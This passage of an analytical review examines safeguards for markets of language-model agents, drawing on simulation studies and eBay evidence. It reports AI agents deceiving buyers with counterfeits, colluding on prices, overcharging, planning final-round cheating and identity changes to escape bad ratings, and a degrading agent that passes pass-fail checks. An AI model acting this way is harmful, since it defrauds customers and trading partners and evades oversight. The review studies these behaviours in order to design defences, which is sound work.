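A companion test suggests that most of the welfare loss can be tax revenue. A 15% tax lowered welfare from 165.1 to 140.0, a drop of 15.2%. If the tax had taken 15% of the gains and had no other effect, welfare would have fallen to 140.3. Aiersilan and Savitt say the tax also reduced the number of trades, but the lost trades can't have been worth much if welfare fell by hardly more than the tax itself.

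The main test is harder to interpret because its 10% tax lowered welfare by 20%. Each trader may have paid 10% of the whole surplus, so the loss would again be almost entirely tax revenue. Or the tax may have changed which agents traded and how often. The slight rise in toxicity at higher tax rates suggests the mix of trades changed somewhat.

The tax and the loss of reputation over time account for nearly half of the estimated 42% welfare loss under strict governance. If the tax revenue went to somebody and the reputation bonuses represented no real gain, the true loss would be much smaller. A tax that doesn't change anyone's behaviour would still be pointless as a safeguard, but it would lower welfare only slightly.

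### Tests with language models

Aiersilan and Savitt also ran a few tests with agents built on language models. In one, agents using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, made 305 proposals, eight times as many as the scripted agents. Their average *p* was 0.752, and their payoffs were almost the same as the scripted agents' (0.544 compared with 0.551), so the scoring method gives sensible results for language-model agents. But the test doesn't show how they would respond to a tax or the threat of suspension, and agents that make eight times as many proposals might respond very differently from the scripted agents.

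In a second test, Aiersilan and Savitt gave adversarial instructions to two 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found no significant effect in any of 19 comparisons after correcting for multiple testing. They describe this as evidence that the models' safety training held up. But the test had only 54 runs, so it could easily have missed a modest effect, and they acknowledge elsewhere that a limited budget weakened their statistics.

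In the Claude tests, agents explicitly instructed to be safe scored slightly higher on toxicity because the scoring method wrongly counted their cautious language as a lack of cooperation. A platform that suspended agents based on such a score could penalise the careful ones.

In a third test, GPT-4o mini turned down about 73 of 80 possible trades in a market with deceptive agents. Aiersilan and Savitt compare this to Akerlof's market for lemons. The comparison is plausible, but if the model also turned down most trades in an honest market, it would just be reluctant to trade. If deception does make agents withdraw this readily, an ungoverned market could lose far more business than the scripted simulations suggest, which would strengthen the case for safeguards.

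The scoring method did better in a simulated case of gradual decline. An agent cut its costs by 98% over 579 interactions by doing steadily worse work, but still passed every pass-or-fail test. The trend in toxicity revealed the decline, as did three other continuous measures. Monitoring such measures could help a platform act before an agent fails outright, without necessarily slowing trades.

### When a safe score means an empty market

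Half the agents in the study's most hostile scenario were adversarial. After an early period of exploitation, trade stopped and never resumed. Aiersilan and Savitt say that the safety mechanisms eventually shut the market down. Toxicity was averaged over accepted trades, so the periods without trade did not affect it. For the whole run it was 0.308, close to the ungoverned market's 0.300. An operator who watched only toxicity would think this market was almost as safe as the ungoverned one.

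SWARM's documentation reports a similar pattern across 11 scenarios run with the same software. Markets broke down once adversarial agents made up somewhere between 37.5% and 50% of the population, and adjusting the safeguards delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. The documentation describes collusion detection, which looks for pairs of agents with suspicious trading patterns, as the critical safeguard. Only one in seven agents in the strict market was adversarial, so its results provide little evidence about which safeguards work when bad agents are much more common.

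## Which safeguards beat informal trust as bad actors multiply?

In Ng and Shen's barter market, the share of planted cheats rose from zero to nearly half of all traders. A neutral mediator protected honest agents much better than informal trust, which relied on messages and memory, but the mediator charged no fee. Two other safeguards also did better than informal trust, by margins small enough to be due to chance, and the remaining four did worse.

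### A market with memory

Eighteen agents running on the language model DeepSeek-V3 traded three goods for 200 rounds. Each agent could make only one of the goods, and making an item lowered its utility (the score it tried to maximise) by 1 unit. Consuming an item of either of the other two goods raised its utility by 3 units, so swapping one item for another left both sides 2 units better off. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and send nothing back. A fifth of all stock spoiled every round, which stopped agents from living off reserves.

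In the baseline market, which had no added safeguard, each agent could see how often every past partner had cheated and the details of their recent trades. Agents could also message their neighbours privately and post public warnings. The baseline therefore tested natural reputation, and a safeguard had to improve on it to be worth having. Agents were told in their prompts that they had no obligation to cooperate, so unlike the RepuNet experiments, this test didn't depend on altruists.

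Ng and Shen added four cheats after round 50, four more after round 100 and another eight after round 150. These cheats took goods and never delivered any. The original 18 agents stayed throughout. Ng and Shen call them honest, although they too could cheat. The table shows the average utility each of them gained in every block of 50 rounds.

| Safeguard | No cheats | 18% cheats | 31% cheats | 47% cheats | Whole run |
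|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 388 | 402 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Freedom to change neighbours | 339 | 342 | 335 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Regulator | 318 | 316 | 336 | 319 | 1,288 |
| None (messages and memory) | 318 | 310 | 298 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 285 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Published score | 283 | 306 | 259 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints | 206 | 242 | 214 | 189 | 852 |
| Paid sanctions | 189 | 175 | 161 | 160 | 685 |

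The baseline result favors light governance. Even when nearly half the traders always cheated, honest agents earned only 11% less than they had before any cheaters arrived.

The conditions were easy, though. The cheats kept their names and cheated every time, so a victim could identify a cheat after one bad trade. Cheats that came back under new names, or traded honestly for 20 rounds first, would probably have done more damage. Honest agents also kept all their honest neighbours, because the cheats joined the market without replacing anyone.

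### Where each safeguard breaks even

A safeguard breaks even at the share of cheats where honest agents' utility reaches the baseline in the table. The regulator, which issues warnings, fines and suspensions, broke even with no cheats in the market, when utility was 318 both with the regulator and in the baseline. At the highest share of cheats, utility was 319 with the regulator and 283 in the baseline, a gain of 13%. The regulator also produced the most equal market. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same, was 0.068 with the regulator and 0.221 with mediation.

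Some of the regulator's lead may come from rules unrelated to cheating. It also penalised agents that produced less than half the normal amount for three rounds, or that completed fewer than two trades in five rounds, which could have raised utility by making honest agents trade more. The cheating agents followed a fixed script, like Aiersilan and Savitt's agents, so only suspension could stop them.

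Contracts started 47 units behind the baseline and finished 4 ahead. A straight line between the last two blocks puts their break-even point at about 43% cheats, an extreme threat level.

The number of trades fell from 12,563 in the baseline to 2,717 with contracts, which Ng and Shen attribute to the extra steps and the risk of a penalty. Agents breached 708 of the 3,330 contracts that came due and lost 6 units for each breach. Yet honest agents earned only 7% less than in the baseline, so the average trade must have produced more than four times as much utility, presumably because agents traded larger quantities. The mediated market had a third fewer trades than the baseline, but honest agents there earned 29% more. The drop in trades is therefore a poor measure of a safeguard's cost.

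Contracts may also have displaced informal trade. If each honoured contract counts as one trade, only about 95 trades in 200 rounds took place without a contract, even though agents could still trade on trust.

Complaints and paid sanctions lost heavily from the start and never came close to breaking even. Under the sanctions rule, an agent could spend 1 unit to destroy 3 of another agent's units. Ng and Shen suggest that agents rarely complained, because they had to pay a fee to complain and a fine if the complaint failed, and that they left sanctioning to others. Such low use could explain why the two safeguards didn't help, but not why they did so much harm, since agents that ignore a complaints procedure should earn about as much as agents that have none.

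The figures for complaints are hard to explain if agents rarely filed them. With the fees described earlier and a 5-unit penalty for a guilty offender, a complaint between two of the original agents destroys 3 units whether it succeeds or fails. To lose 112 units each in the first block through complaints alone, these agents would have had to file about 37 complaints each in 50 rounds. Perhaps the threat of a complaint made agents reluctant to trade, or perhaps this was an unlucky run.

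Agents that could see the published score for free did worse than the baseline in every block, even the one without cheats. One possible reason is that they avoided partners whose scores had dropped after a single lapse.

Scores seemed to help when agents could also drop a neighbour who cheated and ask to trade with someone more reliable. Agents in that version of the market finished 143 units ahead of the baseline.

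The baseline's fixed set of neighbours artificially limited informal trust, since buyers in many real marketplaces can already choose any seller. If the version with changeable neighbours is closer to how informal trust would work in an open market, then only mediation beats informal trust, because the regulator's 1,288 units fall short of that version's 1,352. This comparison is generous to informal trust, however, because the version also included published scores.

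### What a mediator could charge

When both sides hand a trade to the mediator, neither can cheat. Agents used it for 58% of their trades, and nobody cheated in the rest. Ng and Shen think having a mediator available deterred cheating even in direct trades. Agents may instead have dealt directly with partners they already trusted and used the mediator with everyone else. In that case, mediation worked well partly because agents could tell from natural reputation when they needed it.

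Ng and Shen set the mediator's fee at zero, so its lead leaves out the cost of mediation. Over the whole run, the 18 honest agents gained 6,246 more units in total than in the baseline, and the market had about 4,815 mediated trades. A fee above roughly 1.3 units per mediated trade would have wiped out that gain, if honest agents had paid all the fees and used the mediator just as often.

A one-for-one swap creates 4 units of utility for the two sides combined, so the mediator could have charged about a third of that. If agents used the mediator at a steady rate, the break-even fee rose from about 0.6 units per trade with no cheats to 1.9 units with 47% cheats.

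Software that swaps countable goods should cost much less than this to run, but a competent review of a code audit might cost more than a third of the gain from the audit.

Oddly, honest agents in the mediated market earned more as cheats arrived. Their earnings rose from 359 units in the first block to 407 in the last, probably because they were getting better at using the mediator. Ng and Shen describe the rise as recovery under pressure, but recovery alone wouldn't raise earnings above their starting level. No run lasted 200 rounds without cheats, so the effects of experience can't be separated from those of cheating. If agents were also learning in the baseline, cheats did more harm there than the 11% fall suggests.

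### How much could be luck?

Ng and Shen ran each version of the market only once, and a later test suggests how much luck might matter. In it, they replaced the scripted cheats in the mediated market with saboteurs that used a language model, and tried six versions of the saboteurs' instructions. With the first version, honest agents' utility rose 14%, from 1,556 to 1,773, although saboteurs would be expected to lower it.

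Ng and Shen suggest that these clumsy saboteurs accidentally acted as extra trading partners. They may be right, but the 217-unit difference could also be due to chance. The most damaging version lowered utility by 206 units, about as much as the sabotage that seemed to help raised it.

If luck can move a result by about 217 units, only three safeguards clearly differ from the baseline. Mediation gained 347 units, while complaints lost 357 and paid sanctions lost 524. Changeable neighbours, the regulator, contracts and the published score all differ from the baseline by between 79 and 143 units. The regulator's growing lead is slightly more persuasive than its total, because the regulator started level and pulled ahead after the cheats arrived. Even so, repeating the two runs a few times could easily reverse the order.

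Ng and Shen also ran their sabotage tests only in the mediated market, even though their definition of a robust safeguard requires a comparison with an unprotected one. They define such a safeguard as one that keeps honest agents' utility positive under the strongest attack, relative to an unprotected market under the same attack. Honest agents in the mediated market still earned 1,350 units under the worst attack, more than they earned in the baseline against scripted cheats.

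The baseline might have suffered more, because false rumours could do serious harm where traders rely entirely on memory and messages. Part of the attack worked by spreading suspicions that honest agents could not check, and in rounds 51 to 100, those agents traded with one another 28.5% less than they had when the cheats were scripted.

### Why one-off games give a different answer

Ng and Shen based their study partly on *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared safeguards in much simpler settings. *CoopEval* had six versions of language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play four games in which players are tempted to cheat but all do better if everyone cooperates. In one of these, the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheat got 3 and the other player got 0.

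The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0% means everyone cheats and 100% means everyone cooperates. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated users gradually switching to the models that earned the most. They could not run this simulation for the two versions with changing partners.

| Arrangement | Initial mix of models | After users switch |
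|---|---|---|
| Partners meet once | 7% | 2% |
| Same partner every round | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, with their recent records | 32% | – |
| New partners, with their records and their partners' records | 23% | – |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

The 7% figure applies to strangers who meet once and know nothing about each other, so it is not evidence that natural reputation fails. Ng and Shen cite it as evidence that models cheat unless a formal mechanism stops them. But Tewolde and colleagues count repeated meetings and access to a partner's record as mechanisms, and the barter market's baseline already had both.

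The other rows give mixed support to light governance. Repeated dealings with the same partner worked fairly well, and very well once users switched to better models. Records about strangers worked badly, which is a concern for large marketplaces where the same two agents rarely meet twice.

In theory, those records should have been enough to sustain cooperation. Players had an 80% chance of another round, and in the prisoner's dilemma a 50% chance makes cooperation worthwhile if cheats can expect others to cheat them from then on. But the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no history. Reputation also worked slightly better when another round was less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The earlier calculations with discount factors assume rational traders, and these models didn't always behave like them.

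The barter market probably produced better results partly because agents there could refuse to trade. In the games, a player matched with a known cheat had to play anyway and could punish the cheat only by cheating in return, which damaged its own record. Fuller records made cooperation slightly worse, even though they should have helped later partners recognise justified punishment. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the extra information may have confused the models.

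The results for contracts also differ sharply between the two studies. Contracts did best in the games, where almost everyone cheated without them. In the barter market, informal trade already worked, so contracts could add much less. The games also left out the cost of making a contract, since players proposed terms and voted on them without being charged for the extra computation. In the break-even formula, Tewolde and colleagues tested contracts with *r* (the share of cheating that reputation already stops) close to zero and *c* (the cost of the safeguard) equal to zero.

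The choice of model may also matter. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that contracts are too complicated for weaker models, and DeepSeek-V3 is older than most of the models they tested.

Contracts helped some models more than others. On the scale used in the table, Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning turned off scored 114%, meaning it gained more than it would have if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 56%, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice". A binding contract protects an agent from broken promises, but it can also lock it into bad terms.

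### When the traders trust each other too much

Natural reputation protects traders from one another, but it can't protect customers from sellers who cooperate to raise prices, because those sellers have no complaint about each other. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested safeguards against such collusion.

In one simulation, two firms run by language models sold the same two products and chose how much of each to make. Prices rose when total output fell. The firms could not message each other, but they could see past quantities and prices. If each firm left one product to the other, both could limit supply and charge customers more.

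Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three versions of this market. In the first, the firms had no rules, and in the second, their prompts banned collusion. In the third, software monitored the firms' output and market shares, and responded to signs of collusion with warnings, fines and suspensions. Fines ranged from 35% to 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Ng and Shen adapted this system for the regulator in their barter market.

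| Average result | No rules | Written ban | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion level (0 to 4) | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Firms' total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Enforcement reduced collusion in all six combinations of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each version had 90 runs divided among these combinations, which is much stronger evidence than a single run. The written ban made no reliable difference. With GPT-5 Mini running both firms, average collusion was higher with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93).

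The theory behind the penalties resembles the earlier rule for random audits. Collusion doesn't pay if

*pS* ≥ Δ*π*

where *p* is the chance that the evidence triggers a penalty, *S* is the expected loss from the penalty, and Δ*π* is the extra profit from colluding. Suppose collusion earns a firm an extra $300 a round and the software has an even chance of penalising it each round. The penalty then has to cost at least $600. If the software has an even chance of acting only once every five rounds, the firm earns an extra $1,500 in that time and the penalty has to cost at least $3,000. A deposit can serve as the penalty, as in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), where forfeiting $8 turns a successfully challenged false claim into a $2 loss.

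Most firms broke the rules despite the threat of penalties. The software took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. A marketplace that copied this system would need to handle many cases, and some firms would dispute the findings.

The results don't show whether enforcement was worth its cost, because Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues don't report how much customers gained or how much the system cost to run. The firms' profits fell by about $13,000, but that figure includes fines as well as lost income from collusion, so it doesn't measure customers' savings.

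Their measure of collusion is also very close to what the software punished. Both depend on how far each firm specialises in one product and how far one firm dominates each product's sales. Firms received notices from the software to diversify, so a firm could improve its measured collusion level by making some of both products while keeping total output low.

Diversifying can even be wasteful. In the earlier experiment that this study replicates, some pairs of firms had opposite costs: one firm could make the first product for $40 and the second for $50, and the other firm's costs were reversed. If each firm switched ten units to its more expensive product, total output of each product would stay the same, but their combined costs would rise by $200 a round. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured specialisation against a competitive benchmark, which allows for some of these cost differences.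 Customers would still benefit from diversification only if prices fell.

The same basic system of warnings, fines and suspensions therefore had a large effect on collusion but at most a modest effect on barter. A likely reason is that honest agents in the barter market could avoid most cheats without help, while customers in the collusion experiment had no such defence.

### The cost of making decisions

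Diagon, the experimental market where agents hire one another for tasks, had no planted cheats in its main runs, so it is more useful for studying the cost of trading. Liu and colleagues ran it for 24 rounds with 25 agents from five model families. Agents that traded ended with an average of $166.0, compared with $50.5 for agents that had to do all their own tasks. Liu and colleagues report this as 3.2 times the wealth.

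That comparison overstates the benefit of trade. In the market, an agent that hired another agent received the full reward for a task even if the work was useless, while a self-sufficient agent's reward depended on the quality of its work. Of the 1,957 trades in three runs, 718 produced work that scored zero. Real clients would either stop paying in full for such work or bear the loss themselves. Scaling the traders' $166 by their average quality score of 0.545 gives about $90. This rough figure ignores costs, but it suggests that trade was still worthwhile, though its advantage was much smaller than 3.2 to 1.

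About 42% of trades ended in a dispute, but Diagon counts a dispute whenever the buyer pays less than 95% of the agreed price. Most disputes were over bad work. Buyers underpaid in 14% of the 1,161 trades where the work scored at least half marks, and these cases made up only about a fifth of all disputes.

The penalty for bad work was arguably too light. Buyers had to pay at least half the agreed price, which protects honest sellers from unfair buyers but also meant that sellers got paid for failed work. Buyers paid an average of 59% of the price for work that scored zero, so a seller with a $4 contract could expect about $2.37 for delivering nothing of value.

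Diagon's most important result for governance is that the market collapsed when tasks were small. In the main runs, Liu and colleagues multiplied both the reward and the cost of doing each task by ten, to represent larger bundles of work. Without this adjustment, agents went bankrupt because the gain from a task did not cover the cost of the computation needed to find it, bid on it, choose a winner and judge the result.

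Agents that lose the bidding still pay for their computation. Suppose ten agents each spend 2 cents deciding whether and how to bid. Together they spend 20 cents before anyone starts work, which may be acceptable for a $5 task but not for one that would create only 15 cents of value. Contracts, complaints and choices about using a mediator require more decisions, and agents pay for that computation too. A safeguard with no fee can therefore still make a market for very small tasks unworkable.

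Liu and colleagues also found that more information could have unwelcome effects. When agents could see which family of models each trader came from, the share of trades between different families fell from 86% to 67%. If the five families were equal in size and agents ignored family, the share would be about 83%. So agents showed a preference for their own family only when they could see which family each trader came from.

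Hu and colleagues propose tying each agent's record to its exact software. A possible drawback is that buyers might judge the software instead of the record, which would harm the market if they passed over better sellers as a result. A platform could avoid this by checking the software and showing buyers only the record.

Instructions to behave well worked poorly here too. Agents told to be honest got into more disputes because they were stricter about poor work. Agents told to be adversarial mostly withdrew into trading with their own family, and their disputes increased less. A platform that relied on its traders' instructions to control cheating would take a considerable risk.

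The evidence for these side effects is limited because Liu and colleagues ran each variation only once. They ran the main market three times and got similar results, with average wealth between $153.6 and $177.0 and disputes in 40% to 44% of trades. A fall of 19 percentage points in trade between families is therefore probably not due to chance, but smaller differences between single runs are less reliable.

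Liu and colleagues conclude that agent markets create value only under proper governance. Their experiments can't establish this, because none removed ratings or the minimum payment while still allowing trade. The self-sufficient agents had no ratings, but they also had nobody to trade with. A market without safeguards might have collapsed or done nearly as well as Diagon.

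## What does enforcement add to reputation?

Enforcement adds most where ratings have little effect on what buyers do. In one simulation where buyers bought everything on offer regardless of sellers' ratings, deposits that sellers forfeited for false claims raised the market's total gain by 55%. On eBay, which already had a working reputation system, buyer protection raised total welfare by an estimated 2.9%.

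### How a warrant changes the sums

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* describes a simulation called TruthMarketTwin, in which ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. Sellers chose whether to make good or poor items and how to advertise them, and buyers learned the true quality only after paying. The platform fixed the price at $8 for any item advertised as good and $3 for any advertised as poor.

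In one version of the market, buyers could rely only on ratings. In the other, sellers could also attach a warrant to a listing. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge a warranted claim and would receive $8 from the seller if an item advertised as good turned out to be poor.

| Sale | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Good item sold as good | $4 | $4 |
| Poor item sold as poor | $1 | $1 |
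| Poor item sold as good | $6 | −$4 |
| Poor item sold as good, with a successful challenge | −$2 | $3 |

Let *p* be the share of false warranted claims that buyers successfully challenge. A cheating seller then earns an average of 6 − 8*p* dollars per sale, which is less than an honest seller's $4 when *p* is above one quarter. The paper's appendix contains a derivation of the same threshold.

The threshold of one quarter is right for a seller that is short of customers, because it compares one honest sale with one false one. A seller that is short of money can make more sales by cheating, since a good item costs $4 to make and a poor one costs $2. Each seller had $18 a round to spend on production, enough for four good items or nine poor ones. Four honest sales earn $16, while nine false warranted claims earn 54 − 72*p* dollars, so cheating becomes the worse choice only when *p* is above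 about 53%, roughly twice the one-quarter threshold.

Where ratings do affect sales, the deposit can be smaller. As calculated earlier, a seller with no future business needs a deposit of more than $20 if buyers can prove only one false claim in ten. If getting caught would also cost the seller $15 in lost future profits, a deposit of just over $5 is enough.

### Most of the gain came from extra production

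The researchers ran each version of the market five times. A "counterfeit" here is a poor item sold as a good one.

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeits sold | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Good items sold | 216 | 365 |
| All trades | 357 | 462 |
| Sellers' profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Buyers and sellers both did much better with warrants than with ratings alone. The number of counterfeits varied a lot from run to run, with a standard deviation of 21.5 under ratings alone and 9.4 with warrants, but the gains to buyers and sellers were too large to be due to chance.

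The rise in total welfare came entirely from the 149 extra good items. An honest sale of a good item adds $8 to the total, while an honest sale of a poor item adds $2. A counterfeit also adds $2, because the seller earns $6 and the buyer loses $4, so the drop in counterfeits mainly moved money from sellers to buyers.

Buyers bought every item on offer both with and without warrants, so the growth in trade must have come from sellers listing more. The researchers instead suggest that trade grew because buyers saw warrants as a sign of credibility. At the stated production costs, sellers left about 36% of their budgets unspent under ratings alone and 8% with warrants. Some of that money may have gone unspent because sellers that returned under a new name couldn't list anything that round.

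Every item sold, so a bad rating never lost a seller a sale. According to the appendix, a seller interested only in profit should therefore have cheated every time under ratings alone, and *r* in the break-even formula (the share of cheating that reputation already stops) should have been zero. But only 13% of sales were counterfeits, so the GPT-4o sellers were far more honest than they had an incentive to be.

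The incentives don't explain the effect of warrants either. Warrants were optional and unwarranted items sold just as well, so a profit-seeking seller would have left the warrant off its false listings and kept the full $6. The appendix also makes this point. One possible explanation is that the rules for warrants described the penalties for misleading buyers, and reading them made sellers more careful.

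The reported totals also show no forfeited deposits or challenge fees. Sellers' profit and buyers' gain equal the number of items sold multiplied by the payoffs for unchallenged sales. Either no buyer ever won a challenge, or the totals omit these payments, so the results can't show whether buyers challenged enough false claims to pass the threshold.

### The last round and the price war

Deposits have a clear theoretical advantage at the end of a market, when a seller has no future business to protect. When asked in each round of a ratings-only market to imagine that it was the final round, every seller answered that it would switch to poor items to maximise its profit. About 63% also said that they would take a new name if they had a bad record, and sellers did so about 11 times per run.

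The final-round question was hypothetical and somewhat leading, and sellers in markets with warrants were not asked it. The reasoning sellers wrote before listing their goods is better evidence. Under ratings alone, sellers who chose to sell counterfeits wrote more about deception in the last three rounds, while with warrants the amount stayed flat.

The researchers then pressured sellers by posting an alarming message in a chat that all the sellers could read. The message was about higher platform fees, a price war or an urgent loan payment.

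| Message | Counterfeits, ratings only | Counterfeits, with warrants | Rise in total welfare from warrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher fees | 7.4 | 0.0 | 8% |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 | 6% |
| Loan payment | 9.6 | 1.0 | 5% |

Warrants barely reduced deception in the price war, and with standard deviations of 6.6 and 7.8 the small difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers attribute the weak effect to the price war squeezing the profit from honest sales, but the message changed no prices. Even a real price cut would not have changed the threshold at which cheating stops paying, because it lowers honest and dishonest profit by the same amount. If the price of a good item fell by $1, honest sales would earn $3 and counterfeits $5, and the threshold would still be one quarter.

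Even with only ratings, all three markets under pressure had fewer counterfeits than the calm market had with warrants. Chat between sellers, which the calm market lacked, may have encouraged honesty, though the messages themselves could also have contributed. The benefit of warrants depends heavily on how badly a market does without them. They raised total welfare by 55% in the calm market, but by only 5% to 8% in the markets under pressure.

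The sellers ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and cheated much less than purely self-interested sellers would. A newer model that pursued profit more consistently would probably do more damage if ratings were the only safeguard. It might also cheat safely by leaving off the warrant, unless buyers refused goods without one.

### What the simulation leaves out

TruthMarketTwin omits three kinds of overhead: idle deposits, imperfect verification and false challenges.

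Only production costs counted against a seller's budget, so posting a deposit tied up no money. If the $8 deposit had also come out of the $18 budget, a warranted good item would have required $12. A seller could then have made one, plus three poor items sold honestly, for a profit of $7. It could have earned $9 by making nine poor items instead. According to the appendix, much of the gain from warrants would disappear in this case.

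A deposit is less of a burden for sellers who can borrow. At 10% annual interest, an $8 deposit costs less than 2 cents a week. But the deposit has to stay in place until the buyer has had time to find a fault. That might take six months for a code audit, and the interest would then be 40 cents, a tenth of the seller's profit.

Verification in the simulation was instant and never wrong. If a real reviewer could identify only half of the false claims submitted for review, buyers would have to challenge more than half of all false claims to reach a *p* of one quarter. If the reviewer could identify fewer than a quarter, an $8 deposit couldn't deter cheating even if buyers challenged every false claim.

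Enforcement can also penalize honest sellers by mistake. If they wrongly lose their deposit on 5% of sales, their average profit falls from $4 to $3.60, and buyers have to successfully challenge 30% of false claims instead of 25%.

Such mistakes would also attract dishonest buyers. A challenge costs $1 and wins $8, so a buyer who received a good item would profit from challenging it if the reviewer made a mistake more than one time in eight. The platform could discourage this by giving the buyer only $2 of a forfeited deposit and keeping the rest. Challenging would then be profitable only if it succeeded more than half the time, and a seller who cheated would still lose $8. But genuine victims would recover much less of their loss.

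### When buyers cannot tell what they needed

Economists use the term "credence goods" for services that a buyer can't fully judge even after receiving them. A car owner may know that the car now runs, but not whether it needed the expensive repair on the bill. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates such a market with GPT-5.1.

Four buyers each had a problem that was equally likely to be big or small, and only the four sellers could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and fixed only small problems. An expensive one cost 6 and fixed either kind. A buyer gained 10 if the treatment worked, and got 1.6 by staying out of the market. Sellers could cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem, giving the expensive one for a small problem, or charging for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one.

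When buyers and sellers met only once, most markets without rules collapsed. Buyers entered only if the researchers had told sellers to maximise both sides' combined payoff, and those sellers set prices so low that they lost money. Under a liability rule, which forced sellers to fix the problem, every buyer entered. Sellers still overcharged where they could, but this only moved money from buyers to sellers.

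Liability here worked perfectly and cost nothing, much like the mediator in Ng and Shen's barter market. Sellers could not choose to leave a problem unsolved. The result shows how much a market could gain if buyers could rely on getting a working solution, but it does not measure what holding sellers liable would cost in practice.

Erlei and Meub also ran markets for 16 rounds, with and without reputation. With reputation, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before but couldn't see other buyers' experiences. Some markets had a verifiability rule, which prevented overcharging by letting buyers confirm which treatment they had received. The table shows the share of the possible gains from trade that each market achieved. The human figures come from an earlier laboratory experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter with almost the same set-up.

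| Sellers | Without reputation | With reputation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 13% | 14% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 47% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own payoff | 50% | 19% |
| People, verifiable treatment | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal, verifiable treatment | 9% | 50% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own payoff, verifiable treatment | 20% | 35% |

Reputation helped in five of the six comparisons and did serious damage in the other. In that market, buyers who could recognise sellers earned a total of $55, but they could have had about $102 by staying out of the market. With 15 runs of each version, chance is an unlikely explanation. But a single sentence in the sellers' instructions reversed the effect of reputation, which is a good reason not to rely on any one of these figures.

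The buyers behaved more consistently. They entered once prices were low enough and kept buying from sellers that cheated them. They could not tell whether they had paid for an unnecessary treatment, but they could tell when their problem remained unsolved, and even then they did little to punish the seller. The sellers told to maximise their own payoff planned to give the cheap treatment for essentially every big problem. Reputation did not restrain them because they lost little business by cheating.

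These findings support the case for enforcement, since a penalty works even if buyers don't shop around. They give less support to weaker safeguards such as verifiability, which helped people but often lowered the AI agents' gains, partly because it removed sellers' income from overcharging and led them to charge more elsewhere. Erlei and Meub did not test liability in the 16-round markets, so they did not measure what liability would add to reputation.

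### Evidence from people

The best evidence comes from eBay. *Reputation and Regulations* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2016) studies the effect of adding buyer protection to a market that already awarded reputation badges to good sellers. It estimates that buyer protection increased total welfare by 2.9%. Sellers offered better quality, and more low-quality sellers left the market.

Buyer protection also reduced the extra amount that buyers would pay a seller with a badge, presumably because a buyer who can get a refund has less to fear from an unknown seller. This smaller premium could have weakened the incentive to earn a badge, but quality rose overall, so the new penalties evidently more than offset any such effect.

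Similarly, Che, Katayama and colleagues found in *Warranty, Seller Reputation, and Buyer Experience* that a warranty raised the final auction price of cars on eBay, but by less when the seller had an established reputation. So enforcement and reputation are partly substitutes, and enforcement is worth most to sellers without a record. That matters for agent markets, where honest newcomers may otherwise have to accept poor terms before anyone trusts them. In the eBay postcard experiment described earlier, the established name was worth about 8% on each sale, and a warrant could let a good newcomer earn some of that premium at once.

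Buyer protection doesn't always help. Cai, Jin and colleagues (2013) studied the early years of Eachnet, a Chinese site similar to eBay, and found that stronger protection was associated with worse evaluations of sellers and slower growth. In their model, protected buyers become more trusting, which attracts dishonest sellers and can lead them to cheat more.

The difference may be who pays for refunds. Suppose a platform refunds the buyer of a counterfeit and never recovers the money. The seller keeps its $6 profit, and buyers have little reason to avoid that seller next time. If the refund comes out of the seller's deposit, the buyer gets the same protection but the seller loses $2. A platform that promises refunds therefore needs some way to collect from the sellers at fault.

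*Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) tested warrants with human buyers and language models as sellers. The experiment had 250 participants and about 5,000 rounds of advertised sales. The models advertised deceptively when only ratings restrained them, and warrants reduced the deception. TruthMarketTwin, a follow-up, reports that warrants also raised honest sellers' profits in that experiment. Mehta worked on both studies, so they are not independent, but the test with human buyers is useful because the buyers in TruthMarketTwin purchased everything they saw.

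It is uncertain how far evidence from people applies to agents. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, found that one-off markets for expert services were generally more efficient when both sides were human than when one or both were AI agents. He attributes this to human sellers' concern for others and to buyers' greater trust. If agent markets have less of either, enforcement could add more to them than it did to eBay.

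### Cheap for honest sellers, expensive for cheats

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) gives a general condition for this kind of safeguard to work. Two common protocols, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, let an agent advertise a skill and explain how to call it. Neither has a standard field for how often the answer is right, so reliable and unreliable agents can publish identical advertisements. Mittal proposes a "trust layer" that adds evidence for each claim, test tasks with known answers, and a lasting reputation for each agent.

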